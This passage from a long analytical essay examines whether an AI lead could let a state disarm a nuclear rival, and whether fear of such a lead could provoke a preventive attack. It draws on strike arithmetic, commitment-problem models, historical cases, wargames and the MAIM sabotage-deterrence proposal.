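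Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, asked in *Foreign Affairs* in 2025 whether AI could remove this obstacle. They told 80,000 Hours that an attacker could destroy all the rival's weapons in what strategists call a "splendid first strike", disable the systems that carry launch orders, shoot down the missiles that survive, or combine these methods.

A missile submarine can hide in the vast ocean for months. Seawater blocks radar, so searchers mostly have to listen, and modern submarines are so quiet that they have occasionally collided with each other. AI could combine faint evidence from sonar, the magnetic disturbance around a steel hull, and satellite radar that may detect a wake on the surface. Underwater drones could then follow each submarine.

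The defender could jam the sensors, play recordings of submarines through underwater loudspeakers or keep its submarines in well-guarded waters near home. Fearon mentions a suggestion to put them in large lakes, such as Lake Superior or Lake Baikal. The US Navy tracked Soviet submarines rather well at times between the 1960s and 1980s, partly because they were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the Atlantic. It never came close to being able to destroy them all at once. One submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so missing one could be catastrophic.

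**Mobile launchers.** Russia and China also carry missiles on large trucks, which they hide in tunnels and under bridges and move at night or under cloud. AI is well suited to finding them because this is a pattern-recognition problem, and China's military parades provide plenty of photographs to train on. The attacker doesn't need exact positions if AI can narrow the search to an area small enough to bombard with nuclear warheads. But the defender can respond cheaply by hanging nets over roads, building decoys and driving the trucks faster. In a crisis, it could also shoot down satellites to open gaps in surveillance.

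A missile defence against a large Russian or Chinese strike would have to track hundreds of missiles moving at about 20 times the speed of sound and hit them in less than 30 minutes. AI could help tell warheads from decoys, but rivals would try to corrupt the training data by staging misleading missile tests. Winter-Levy says the United States is discussing a system that might cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years and stop North Korea's missiles, but not Russia's.

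Even a perfect missile defence would not stop nuclear weapons delivered by other means. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a very long range, and a state could smuggle small nuclear devices into an enemy's cities before a war.

Shanahan's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* explains that nuclear command and control includes everything from monitoring threats and planning to deciding on a launch and sending the order. The American network has more than 150 separate systems. AI wouldn't make it much easier to destroy a bunker 700 metres underground, but an AI-assisted cyberattack might blind early-warning systems or delay launch orders. The attacker couldn't test its malware on the real network, though, because a test that was discovered could look like the start of a war.

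Cutting communications might not prevent retaliation either. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which the commander opens if Britain appears to have been destroyed. The Soviet Union built a system known as Dead Hand to launch its missiles if its leaders were dead.

### The arithmetic of a disarming strike

Suppose an attacker must destroy 100 launchers and has a 99 percent chance of destroying each one. If every attempt is independent of the others, the chance that no launcher survives is

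0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.37

The attacker would therefore face possible retaliation 63 percent of the time. For a 95 percent chance that no launcher survives, it would need to destroy each one with 99.95 percent reliability, or about one miss in 2,000 attempts. These launchers are only one part of the arsenal. If the attacker also had independent 95 percent chances of destroying all the submarines, all the silos and all the bombers, its chance of destroying the whole arsenal would be about 81 percent.

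Real failures wouldn't be independent, because the same satellites, software and plans would guide every attempt. At one extreme, the attack has a 99 percent chance of destroying all 100 launchers and a 1 percent chance of destroying none, perhaps because the defender has learned how to fool the tracking software. Each launcher still has a 99 percent chance of destruction, and the average number of survivors is still one. But the chance that none survives is now 99 percent, instead of the 37 percent expected if failures were independent. The attacker would need to know how its failures were linked as well as how common they were, and it couldn't learn how they were linked from tests on single launchers.

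The most important link is on the defender's side. All the surviving launchers may depend on the same command system, so one failure there could silence all of them. If *c* is the chance of such a failure, *p* the chance of destroying each launcher and *n* the number of launchers,

chance of no retaliation = *c* + (1 − *c*) × *p*ⁿ

With 100 launchers and independent attempts to destroy them, the results are:

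| Chance of destroying each launcher | Command system works | 50% chance it fails | 90% chance it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.003% | 50% | 90% |
| 99% | 37% | 68% | 94% |
| 99.9% | 90% | 95% | 99% |

An attacker that misses one launcher in ten will almost certainly face retaliation if the command system works. Reducing its misses tenfold would still give it only a 37 percent chance of avoiding retaliation. If it instead kept the original miss rate but had a 90 percent chance of disabling the command system, it would have at least a 90 percent chance of avoiding retaliation.

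This assumes that the crews stay silent until the attacker has found them. A state can remove the shared weakness by letting each crew launch without further orders, as Britain's letters may do. In the formula, *c* then falls towards zero. This also raises the risk of an accidental or unauthorised launch. Rendall and colleagues think weaker states that are losing ground might be tempted to automate the decision altogether.

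#### Would destroying most of an arsenal be enough?

An attacker might settle for less than complete success. Many academic specialists think this would be pointless, because even a tenth of Russia's or China's weapons would devastate the United States. American policy has long followed another view, called damage limitation, which holds that losing two cities is very different from losing 20. On that view, AI that could destroy most, but not all, of an arsenal would still make American threats more credible.

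I think advocates of damage limitation are right that the number of cities lost matters, but that doesn't make the advantage decisive. A president who expected to lose two cities would still have a very strong reason not to attack. Limiting the damage might change how much risk each side accepted in a crisis over Taiwan, say, but it wouldn't let the United States dictate how China was governed.

### Would countermeasures keep up?

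Fearon argues that the attacker needs near-certainty about thousands of linked steps that it can't rehearse, while the defender only has to create enough doubt. Decoys, tunnels, random movements and isolated computers can do that, and none of them require advanced AI. Lalwani imagines someone telling the president that an AI system has located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. The president would have to believe that the system had detected every deception, and risk American cities on that belief.

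*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) makes the best case on the other side. Pimpale thinks the main obstacle to a disarming strike has been cost rather than physics, and that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of military hardware to about a tenth. Engineering and paperwork account for much of the price. A star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is pointing, can cost more than $100,000 although its parts may cost a few thousand. A state with a large AI lead could then afford dense networks of radar and laser satellites, fleets of underwater drones and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit. More accurate missiles with smaller warheads could also cut deaths from a strike from millions to tens of thousands, which might weaken the taboo against using nuclear weapons.

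The key number is the cost-exchange ratio, or how much one side must spend to cancel each dollar the other spends. In Pimpale's example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, so the defender loses on cost. A tenfold saving would bring the interceptor down to $1 million, which would only match the cost of the missile. In Pimpale's example of a winning ratio, interceptors cost $100,000, which would take a hundredfold saving. A missile that released several convincing decoys would shift the ratio back against the defender.

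Pimpale's own evidence makes even a tenfold saving look optimistic. At two American rocket companies, research and development accounts for 28 to 48 percent of spending, and sales and administration for 21 to 22 percent. If AI did all of that work for free, costs would fall by roughly 50 to 70 percent. A tenfold saving would also require much cheaper materials, components and factory work. Suppliers could automate too, as the star tracker suggests, but cheaper engineering wouldn't make rocket fuel or welding ten times cheaper.

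Speed is a more serious problem for Fearon's argument than cost. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that nuclear powers have kept their deterrents safe because military technology advanced slowly enough for them to respond, and that AI could end this by automating military research. Decoys take little time to build, but a new class of submarine takes more than a decade. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* expresses doubt that modifying existing systems could fix every weakness that AI might find.

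The advantage of a lead depends on whether the leader can turn AI progress into a usable threat faster than the rival adapts. Large construction projects give the rival warning. For example, the first satellite in a planned American radar network is due to launch only in 2028, and China would see thousands more going up. Better software for analysing existing data gives no such warning. If the United States already had the sensors needed to find Chinese launchers and lacked only the ability to interpret the data, a new model might expose the launchers before China knew anything had changed.

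Fearon's argument is therefore strongest against new weapons and satellite networks, and weakest against a sudden improvement in software. Even with such an improvement, the leader would have to find the submarines as well as the launchers and trust the result enough to attack. I think that during a lead of several months, a disarming strike on Russia or China would still be very unlikely to succeed completely. I am less sure that this holds for a nuclear power with few launchers and a fragile command system.

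### What nobody can foresee

Some advocates would answer that all of this underestimates superintelligence. People can list countermeasures against sensors and missiles they can imagine, but not against something only a far more intelligent mind would invent, just as a general in 1900 could not have planned a defence against nuclear weapons.

Recent progress in mathematics lends this reply some support. In late November 2026, Anthropic announced that its AI had proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, warned the same month that encryption might be at risk, according to Mint's *How to stop doomscrolling about AI*. Much of today's encryption relies on calculations that mathematicians believe are hard but have never proved to be hard. An AI system might find a shortcut, and studying known methods could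 not rule that out.

Fearon suggests a firmer defence, which is to protect launch orders with printed tables of random codes that only the sender and receiver hold. If they keep the tables secret and use each code once, even a superintelligence cannot calculate the next one. A spy could still steal the tables, but that is a more familiar problem. The laws of physics and missing information also limit what a superintelligence can do, although it may still be able to do a great deal within those limits.

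Fearon compares unlimited speculation about AI to Calvinball, the *Calvin and Hobbes* game whose players make up the rules as they go. If we assume that AI can reach isolated computers by blackmailing their operators, and can defeat every other safeguard by some unknown means, no evidence could count against the speculation. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, also warn against assuming a godlike AI, though they think underrating what AI could do is a more common mistake.

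The reply establishes that nobody should put the chance of a decisive breakthrough at zero, and that forecasts of nuclear stability become less reliable the further AI goes beyond human ability. It leaves open whether a breakthrough is likely, whether it would arrive before the follower caught up, and whether a president would trust it. A breakthrough could also favour the defender by making weapons easier to hide. Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, argues that AI may be at least as useful for military deception as for seeing through it.

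A small chance of such a breakthrough may still be worth taking seriously, but it doesn't justify confidence that whoever gets superintelligence first will rule. If decisive power depends on the breakthrough, and its chance is 10 percent, the illustrative 33 percent probability that the whole case for racing holds falls to about 4 percent. If the chance of a breakthrough is 50 percent, that probability falls to about 20 percent.

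### Advantages short of dominance

A lead could be valuable even if every nuclear deterrent survived. Goldstein and Salib expect the leader to do much better in proxy wars, in which nuclear powers support opposite sides without threatening each other's survival. American nuclear weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because the stakes for the United States were too low to make a nuclear threat believable. Goldstein and Salib think that if China led in AI, the United States could still defend its own territory but might lose the ability to police the rest of the world, including the South China Sea.

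An American lead would mainly help the United States defend what it already protects. Fearon guesses that AI will favour defenders in conventional war, because attackers have to cross open ground, exposed to better sensors and weapons. But even a temporary Chinese lead in targeting could be dangerous, because it could help China disable American forces in the Pacific at the start of an attack on Taiwan. The United States could reduce this danger without waiting for AGI by dispersing its missiles and moving them regularly.

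In peacetime, a country with a lead could offer access to its best models, chips or medical discoveries in return for trade concessions or limits on weapons. Such offers work best on countries that want the technology and have no other supplier. Threats work less well, since economic sanctions and cyberattacks have rarely made nuclear-armed states give up things they care about.

A lead also brings influence over standards. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in the same RAND collection as Fearon, propose a cartel of leading states and companies that would require military AI to be distinguishable from civilian AI, for example through special hardware or watermarks. Companies that complied would get access to valuable markets. A country needs leading companies or a very large market to have much say in such a scheme, but it doesn't need a decisive advantage.

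The commercial benefits of a lead are the easiest to observe. The leading American companies earn far more than their Chinese rivals, despite the popularity of cheap Chinese models, and that revenue helps pay for the next generation of chips and models.

Alliances may be the most durable of these advantages. American controls on chipmaking equipment depend on cooperation from the Netherlands and Japan, whose companies make machines that China can't easily replace. The United States could strengthen these partnerships by sharing its best models and the cyber defences built on them. A secret crash programme would offer allies less, because they can't build their industries or armed forces around a model that Washington won't let them use.

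## When a rival would attack first

A lead of several months probably wouldn't let the United States disarm China, but Chinese leaders would have to decide what to do before anyone knew whether it would. If they thought an American crash programme would soon leave them defenceless, they might attack it while they still could. The fourth premise of the case for racing, that rivals do not stop the programme, depends on how Chinese leaders would see that choice.

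Whether a rival would attack first is a question of strategic stability, which has two parts. Crisis stability means that neither side in a confrontation gains by firing first. Two countries that keep all their missiles in easily destroyed silos lack it, because whichever one waits may lose its missiles. Arms-race stability means that neither side gains by building more weapons in peacetime. If one country can shoot down 50 missiles, for example, its rival has a reason to build 50 more.

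*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) identifies a joint American and Soviet statement of 1990 as the only formal agreement on strategic stability. The two governments wanted to remove the incentives for a nuclear first strike, mainly by favouring weapons that would survive one. Chinese strategists write of "asymmetric strategic stability", which also depends on each side remaining vulnerable to the other. AI could weaken stability in two ways. A model that could find hidden launchers would give countries a reason to strike first, and if a country's lead grew with every new data centre, they would also have a reason to build as fast as possible.

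A pre-emptive attack is a response to an enemy attack that seems hours or days away. A preventive attack comes earlier, when nobody is about to strike but the attacker expects to be weaker later. Many international lawyers accept pre-emptive attacks as self-defence, but very few accept preventive ones. Bombing data centres to stop a crash programme would be preventive, although Katzke and Futerman call it pre-emptive. The difference could become very small near the end of a race, if Beijing believed that a model due next week could disarm it.

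### Why a promise would not be enough

War destroys things that both sides want, so there is nearly always a deal that would leave both better off than fighting. In a 1995 article, *Rationalist Explanations for War*, James Fearon asked why states sometimes fail to reach one. One reason is that each side often knows its own strength and resolve better than the other's, and has reasons to bluff. But war can also break out between states that know everything about each other, because of a commitment problem. A state that is about to become much stronger can promise to go on treating its rival as an equal, but no court can make it keep the promise. Knowing this, the rival may prefer to fight while its chances are still good.

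Robert Powell argued in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that the danger of attack comes from large, rapid shifts in power. A state that is gaining power slowly can make concessions along the way to keep its rival from attacking, but a sudden shift doesn't leave time to concede enough.

Suppose two states divide something worth one unit in each of ten periods, such as influence over East Asia. One of them will make a breakthrough after the first period. The other, declining state has a 50 percent chance of winning a war now but only a 10 percent chance afterwards. The winner takes everything for all ten periods, and a war costs the declining state 1. Fighting now is therefore worth

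0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4

To keep the peace, the rising state can offer the declining state at most the whole of the first period. Assume that after the breakthrough each side's share matches its chance of winning a war, so the declining state gets 0.1 in each period. If the lead is permanent, peace is worth at most 1.9 to the declining state. Even the whole of the first period doesn't make up for the nine bad periods that follow, so it attacks.

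If parity returns after two periods, the declining state gets 1 in the first period, 0.1 in each of the next two and 0.5 in each of the remaining seven, or 4.7 in total, so it waits. It also waits if the lead is permanent but a war would reduce its payoff by 4, because fighting is then worth only 1.

With *D* as the number of periods the lead lasts and *c* as the cost of war, the declining state attacks when

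5 − *c* > 5.5 − 0.4 × *D*

At a cost of 1, a lead of four periods is enough to provoke an attack. At a cost of 2 it takes seven periods, at 3 it takes all nine, and at 4 no lead is long enough.

The longer a rival expects the lead to last, the stronger its motive to prevent that lead. This puts the second and third premises of the case for racing in conflict with the fourth. Better security, more chips and automated research would help the American lead last, but would also give China more reason to stop the programme early. Anyone confident that the lead would be long and decisive should be less confident that rivals would leave the programme alone. The 80 percent the earlier illustration gave each premise may therefore be too high here.

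A treaty would face the same difficulty. RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* uses a game-theoretic model and finds that verification becomes less effective as AGI seems closer, because little time remains to punish a state that cheats.

### Do the reasons for racing also justify attacking?

Katzke and Futerman make the best-known version of this argument. They take two assumptions from the advocates of racing and ask what else would follow, without predicting whether superintelligence would in fact be decisive. The assumptions are that the first state to build superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this, act rationally and put their own survival first. If Washington should race because a Chinese superintelligence would be an intolerable threat, then Beijing would see an American one the same way and would have good reason to attack the data centres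 and chip factories behind it.

Advocates have made the threat easy to see. Katzke and Futerman point to Amodei's hope for an "eternal 1991", which Chinese leaders could reasonably understand as a plan for their government to collapse as the Soviet Union did.

The argument has a gap, though, because attacking costs far more than racing, so a belief that justifies a race can fall well short of justifying an attack. A state might sensibly spend 1 percent of its income on a race that it thinks has a 10 percent chance of mattering, but it would need to be much surer before it bombed a nuclear power. Suppose the declining state in the ten-period example thinks the breakthrough might not happen, which would leave the two sides equal. If war costs 1, it attacks only if it puts the chance of a permanent American lead above 42 percent. The threshold rises to 69 percent if war costs 2, and to 97 percent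 if it costs 3.

A rival that puts its survival first also has a reason not to attack, because the United States could retaliate. Katzke and Futerman accept that full-scale American nuclear retaliation would be about as bad for China as an American superintelligence. Their argument therefore depends on China launching a limited attack, with cyber weapons, conventional missiles or perhaps small nuclear weapons, and on both sides wanting to avoid escalation.

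A rival could conceivably attack the programme. In June 2025 Ukrainian drones destroyed some of the bombers that carry Russia's nuclear weapons, and Russia did not respond with a nuclear strike. But the two countries had already been at war for years, and Ukraine was not trying to stop a programme that Russia thought would decide its future.

A limited attack would also gain less than a victory, since it would only delay the breakthrough. In the example, each period of delay is worth 0.4 to the declining state, the difference between an equal share and a tenth. If the state loses 0.5 by striking but delays the breakthrough by two periods, its net gain is 0.3. If there is also a 5 percent chance that the strike escalates into a nuclear war, with a loss of 10, the state would instead lose 0.2 on average.

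#### Three ways out

Katzke and Futerman see only three conditions under which a state could race to superintelligence without a serious risk of war.

The first possibility is that the United States' rivals haven't understood what superintelligence would mean. Katzke and Futerman reply that the rivals then aren't racing, so the main reason to race disappears. That doesn't quite follow, because the United States could race now because it expects China to understand in two years, or because it wants the advantage for its own sake.

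Secrecy is another possibility, but they think it would probably fail because a rival could monitor energy use, construction, supply chains and researchers' movements. Those signs would reveal a large programme without showing how capable its newest model was. Beijing might therefore know about the programme but have to guess how close it was to succeeding.

A rival might also hold back because it thinks it can win. Katzke and Futerman object that this requires a dangerously close race, with no time for safety. The present situation is fairly similar, with Chinese companies a few months behind and learning a great deal from American models. A successful crash programme would remove this reason to hold back.

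Espionage creates a similar dilemma. If China can steal the programme's work, the lead disappears, but if it can't, it has more reason to use force. Strict security against theft might also mean concentrating the programme's people and chips in a few places, which would make the programme easier to destroy.

The American AI industry as it exists today would be very difficult to attack. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* argues that neither country could strike hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. It also argues that either side's intelligence is unlikely to be good enough to justify starting a war, partly because there is no obvious point at which to attack. A merger that moved the best researchers and most of the training compute to one guarded campus would leave an attacker with far fewer targets, and the date of the campus's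 largest training run could give the attacker a deadline.

### Whether leaders would believe it

Whether a state attacks first depends on what its leaders expect, even if they are wrong. In the RAND collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller distinguishes strategic reality from strategic perception. Even if an AI-enabled disarming strike is technically infeasible, a government that thinks its rival is about to manage one may attack. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher who wrote another chapter in the collection, warns of an "imperative to strike first" for a state that expects to lose its deterrent.

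Before attacking, Chinese leaders would have to believe that superintelligence was close, that the United States would get it well before China, and that the United States would use it to bring down the Communist Party or end China's position as a great power. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, points out that there is no fixed threshold that would give the United States supremacy if it got there a week early. Supremacy depends on the gap in capabilities, and China is unlikely to lose its independence if its own models stay nearly as good.

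The evidence that Beijing holds these beliefs is weak, as the reporting on its AI priorities suggested. It is stronger for Washington, where a congressional commission has called for a race to AGI and the official in charge of AI policy has warned against not being first. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* recommends that under some conditions the US government consider military strikes on the data centres that train and run a Chinese AGI system, including before China has built one. Chinese officials could read this American think-tank report and conclude that Americans think AGI is worth a war.

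RAND's *AGI Rideout* (2026), a podcast interview with Mueller and his colleague David Frelinger, treats such expectations as a danger in themselves. Frelinger says countries become rather unpredictable when they act on expectations of the future, and that some of their fears are self-induced. The paper behind the interview, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), recommends that the United States put avoiding disaster on the way to AGI ahead of winning. It proposes making the AI industry harder to damage and preparing defences against an adversary's AI-enabled weapons.

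Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, notes in *Import AI 430* (2025) that if war becomes more likely when leaders believe in powerful AI, then people who advise governments add to the risk by informing them about it. He acknowledges that the alternative is to keep quiet and hope that AI brings stability when it arrives. Silence would also leave governments with no plan for a crisis, and they would probably hear about AGI anyway from the companies that want their money.

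### How likely an attack is

The ten-period example includes the length of the lead and the cost of war, but a real government would consider more than that. From Beijing, the main variables in a decision about preventive attack might look like this:

| Variable | Favours an attack when | An American crash programme |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the shift in power | The lead would defeat nuclear deterrence | Doubtful while submarines and mobile launchers survive |
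| Speed | The rival has no time to adjust | Possibly a few months, if AI automates research |
| Durability | The rival expects never to catch up | Months now, and years only with much better security |
| Certainty | The rival is sure the shift is coming | Low, since AGI has no clear test |
| Effect of an attack | It causes a long delay | Large for one merged site, small for scattered ones |
| Cost | The target can't hit back | Very high against a nuclear power |
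| Alternatives | There are none | Racing, theft, or more and better-hidden missiles |

Only speed clearly favours an attack, though a merger could make one more effective. China also has much safer ways to respond to an American programme than bombing Texas (last row). It can copy the programme's models and enlarge its own nuclear arsenal, which is already growing.

Burdette and Demelash (2025) made the most systematic assessment of this risk in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They built a framework of the variables that shape the pressure for preventive war and used it to examine three scenarios for how that pressure could lead to an attack. They concluded that the probability of war is low in absolute terms, but that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one.

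This second finding is less intuitive because most warnings about preventive war concern the country that is behind. But a leader that expects its rival to catch up is also a declining state. Suppose the leader would win a war today with a probability of 0.9 and expects parity from the next period onwards. If war reduces its payoff by 1, fighting is worth 8. Peace is worth at most 5.5, even if the leader gets everything in the first period, so it attacks. In this example, the leader's temptation is only slightly stronger than the follower's. The bigger difference is that the leader has AGI, so it knows what the technology can do and may expect its own AI to reduce its losses in a war.

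On that reasoning, the United States could become the likelier attacker if its crash programme succeeded, because it might be tempted to destroy Chinese data centres before its monopoly ran out. That would be the first serious test of Aschenbrenner's proposed promise not to use superintelligence offensively. The atomic monopoly offers some reassurance, because the United States expected the Soviet Union to get the bomb eventually and did not attack to stop it. But in the late 1940s the United States had too few bombs to be sure of winning quickly.

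### What states have done before

American officials knew by the early 1960s that China was close to a nuclear test. In July 1963 President Kennedy told his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to find out whether the Soviet Union would take action against the Chinese programme or accept American action. Nikita Khrushchev wasn't interested. American military planners studied air strikes and sabotage, but a State Department study concluded that a small Chinese arsenal would not change the balance of power enough to justify the risks, and that the United States had probably not found every important site.

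President Johnson's senior advisers decided against an unprovoked attack on China's nuclear sites in September 1964, and China tested its first bomb a month later. The device used uranium, although American analysts had expected plutonium, so a strike on the sites they thought most important might have missed the programme's main route to a bomb. The Soviet Union considered an attack in 1969, and one of its diplomats asked an American official how the United States would react. By then China had a few nuclear weapons, and the Soviets did not attack either.

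Israel made the opposite choice on June 7, 1981, when eight of its aircraft bombed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad. Prime Minister Menachem Begin thought that an Iraqi bomb could mean the end of Israel, so he feared an enormous shift in power. An attack was also unusually easy and low-risk, because the target was a single site and Iraq had no nuclear weapons and was already fighting Iran. Begin also had a deadline, because bombing the reactor after it started running could have spread radioactive material over Baghdad.

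The attack destroyed the reactor but may not have delayed an Iraqi bomb. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer found that Saddam Hussein responded by starting a larger and more secret weapons programme. A strike on data centres could likewise turn a mostly commercial American industry into a dispersed military one. It would also fail to eliminate the weights if a copy existed elsewhere.

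These cases suggest that states attack when they expect a disaster, can find the target and don't fear retaliation. A single American AI campus would resemble Iraq's Osirak reactor as a target, but the United States could retaliate far more severely than Iraq could.

Fear of retaliation doesn't always prevent an attack. Japan attacked the United States in December 1941 although its leaders knew that the American economy was many times larger. The United States was building a much bigger navy and had cut off Japan's oil, and Japan had only about two years' supply in storage. Its leaders concluded that their position would get worse every month. American chip controls are less severe than an oil embargo, but they give China some of the same reasons to think that its position will worsen with time. The main difference is that Japan in 1941 did not risk losing all its cities within an hour.

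### Taiwan

A preventive attack on the American programme might begin in Taiwan. TSMC makes most of the world's advanced chips, including Nvidia's, and its main factories there are less than 200 kilometres from the Chinese coast. China could stop most of the American supply with a blockade, without firing at the American mainland. The Communist Party already claims Taiwan, so AI would add a motive to a war that its armed forces have planned for decades.

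Cutting off Taiwan's chips would work slowly, because the chips already in American data centres would keep running. Even if American compute stopped growing and Chinese compute doubled every year, China would need four years to close a sixteenfold gap. A cutoff would therefore do little against a breakthrough six months away. It makes more sense in a long race, but TSMC has started making advanced chips in Arizona, so the United States will gradually depend less on Taiwan.

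The more serious danger may be to Taiwan itself. If an American lead in AI would mainly help the United States defend what it already protects, it would make Taiwan harder to conquer. A Chinese government that intended to take the island eventually might decide that it had to act before the United States gained that lead. This is the same commitment problem, but China cares more about Taiwan than about data centres. It could arise even if nobody believed in superintelligence, as long as Chinese leaders expected better AI to make American missiles and drones much more effective soon.

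Data centres are already military targets. Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026, during its conflict with the United States.

### What happens in exercises

Researchers have used role-playing games to study how leaders might behave on the eve of AGI, since nobody can observe this directly. Katzke and Futerman rely partly on one such game, Intelligence Rising, which explores possible futures for AI. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) drew on the experience of facilitators who had run 43 games over four years. They found that races were destabilising and that players who had fallen behind regularly turned to direct military conflict. Gruetzemacher and colleagues thought a state that had fallen behind would probably feel justified in attacking if no treaty protected its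 independence.

RAND tested the American side of such a crisis in an exercise called Two Moonshots. Participants advised the president in a meeting led by a simulated national security adviser. In the first turn, American intelligence reported that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American company asked for direct government support because it had passed a performance threshold that it said amounted to AGI.

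RAND ran the scenario six times, as *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes. The participants had to judge technical claims they couldn't easily check, including whether the Chinese timetable was realistic and whether the company really had AGI. Their advice depended heavily on what they thought being first would bring. Those who expected a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, fast enough to require bypassing the government's usual procedures. Participants' beliefs about how large and lasting the advantage would be also affected how seriously they considered options that could help American AI but undermine stability with China. Those who worried more about the safety of AI than about falling behind were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with Beijing.

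This fits the theory well, since the same news led people with different beliefs to recommend taking very different risks. It is weaker evidence about how often a real crisis would lead to an attack. Participants in exercises like these know that no city will be destroyed if they are wrong, which probably makes them bolder. Real officials would also have alarmed allies and months of briefings to slow them down, unless they bypassed the usual procedures, as some participants wanted to.

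RAND has since built Breakwater, a game specifically about preventive attacks. In it, a side may use military force, cyber operations or other measures outside normal peacetime conduct, either to secure its own lead or to keep the other from reaching AGI first. According to RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026), the designers want to learn when competitors would resort to such attacks, how beliefs about the pace of AI affect the risks that players accept, and what eases or intensifies the competition. RAND presents its results so far as initial observations and hypotheses from early plays, so they can suggest explanations but can't be used to estimate the probability of war.

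### Would a faster race be safer?

Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell University, thinks the greatest danger comes before AGI. In her chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, she argues that governments in this "pre-AGI zone" can't tell what rivals' systems can do or what rivals intend, so they assume the worst. She compares this period with the years from 1945 to 1962, when uncertainty contributed to repeated crises between the United States and the Soviet Union. The uncertainty may be worse with AI, because satellites can count missiles but can't detect progress in private code and data.

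She concludes that moving quickly and visibly towards AGI could be safer than a long period of uncertainty. She also expects AGI itself to help. It could simulate how a blockade or sanctions would look to the other side, and warn leaders about consequences they had missed. Governments and companies could build separate systems that used common methods for testing such forecasts. If Washington and Beijing then got similar answers about where a crisis was heading, they would be less likely to end up in a war that neither wanted.

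Kreps assumes that governments can follow progress through published tests, the size of training runs and data centres' energy use. She accepts that a state may lose out if it opens up and its rival doesn't, and that errors in a trusted AI system could compound and cause the escalation it was supposed to prevent.

An incident in the spring of 2026 illustrates that last risk. An analyst at US Special Operations Command used a language model to produce an intelligence report, which wrongly indicated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War — and No One Seems to Care* (Biddle, 2026), citing CNN's reporting, recounts that the US military quickly prepared to intercept the ship by force. Kreps could fairly count this as an example of how dangerous the period before AGI is. But it also shows officials acting on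 a mistake that a model had stated confidently, and they might be less inclined to check the output of a more capable model.

More fundamentally, clearer information prevents only one of Fearon's two kinds of war, the kind in which states fight because they have misjudged each other. It doesn't solve the commitment problem, in which a declining state attacks because it correctly expects to grow weaker. Uncertainty may even restrain such a state. In the version of the example where war costs 1, a Chinese leader who puts the chance of a permanent American lead at 30 percent would wait. Convincing evidence that the chance was 90 percent would give that leader a reason to attack.

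Kreps also assumed in 2025 that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away, which would mean a very long period of uncertainty. If AGI arrives within a few years, as many developers now expect, a faster race could shorten that period by much less.

Her argument gives little support to a secret crash programme. She wants countries to treat AGI as shared infrastructure and to show their rivals roughly how far they have got. A secret merged project would leave Beijing facing a faster race with less information about it.

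## Deterrence by threat of sabotage

If China might attack an American crash programme anyway, the two governments could try to use that danger to deter each other from starting one. Each would threaten to sabotage any bid by the other to dominate AI. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed this in *Superintelligence Strategy* in March 2025. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They called the arrangement mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which each side can destroy the other even after absorbing an attack.

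### The ladder of sabotage

MAIM starts from a country's fear that a rival will build superintelligence. If the United States built it and kept control, it could dominate China, and if it lost control, the AI might threaten everyone. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang conclude that China would try to disable the project before it finished, and that the United States would do the same to a Chinese one.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, most want to deter an "intelligence recursion". They define this as fully autonomous AI research, unlike today's research, in which AI helps people. They think it is the most likely way for a small lead to become an overwhelming one.

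The response would climb a ladder:

1. Spies find out what the project is doing.
2. Agents or malware secretly spoil training runs.
3. Open cyberattacks disable data centres or their power supply.
4. Missiles or drones destroy the data centres.
5. The attacker threatens targets that have nothing to do with AI.

The lower steps give the other side a chance to back down, and show the attacker whether it needs to go further.

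Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose ways to keep sabotage from escalating. Governments would discuss which AI projects they could not tolerate and how they would respond. They would build data centres far from cities, so that a strike would kill fewer people, and use inspections to tell a dangerous project from a chatbot service. They would also avoid protecting their sites so heavily that a rival saw the protection as a threat. Simple versions of this form of deterrence, which the paper calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), need no treaty.

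### A prediction and a recommendation

MAIM is both a forecast that states will sabotage each other's projects and advice to organise deterrence around that threat. Its proponents predicted in TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* that MAIM would become "the default regime", then set out what Washington must do to make it work. Wildeford and Delaney complained in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that the original paper blurred the forecast with the advice, and a defender replying under their article agreed that the paper could have been clearer.

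For the planners of a crash programme, MAIM's forecast of sabotage matters more than its merits as a policy. If China would sabotage the programme, they have a problem whether or not they support the policy.

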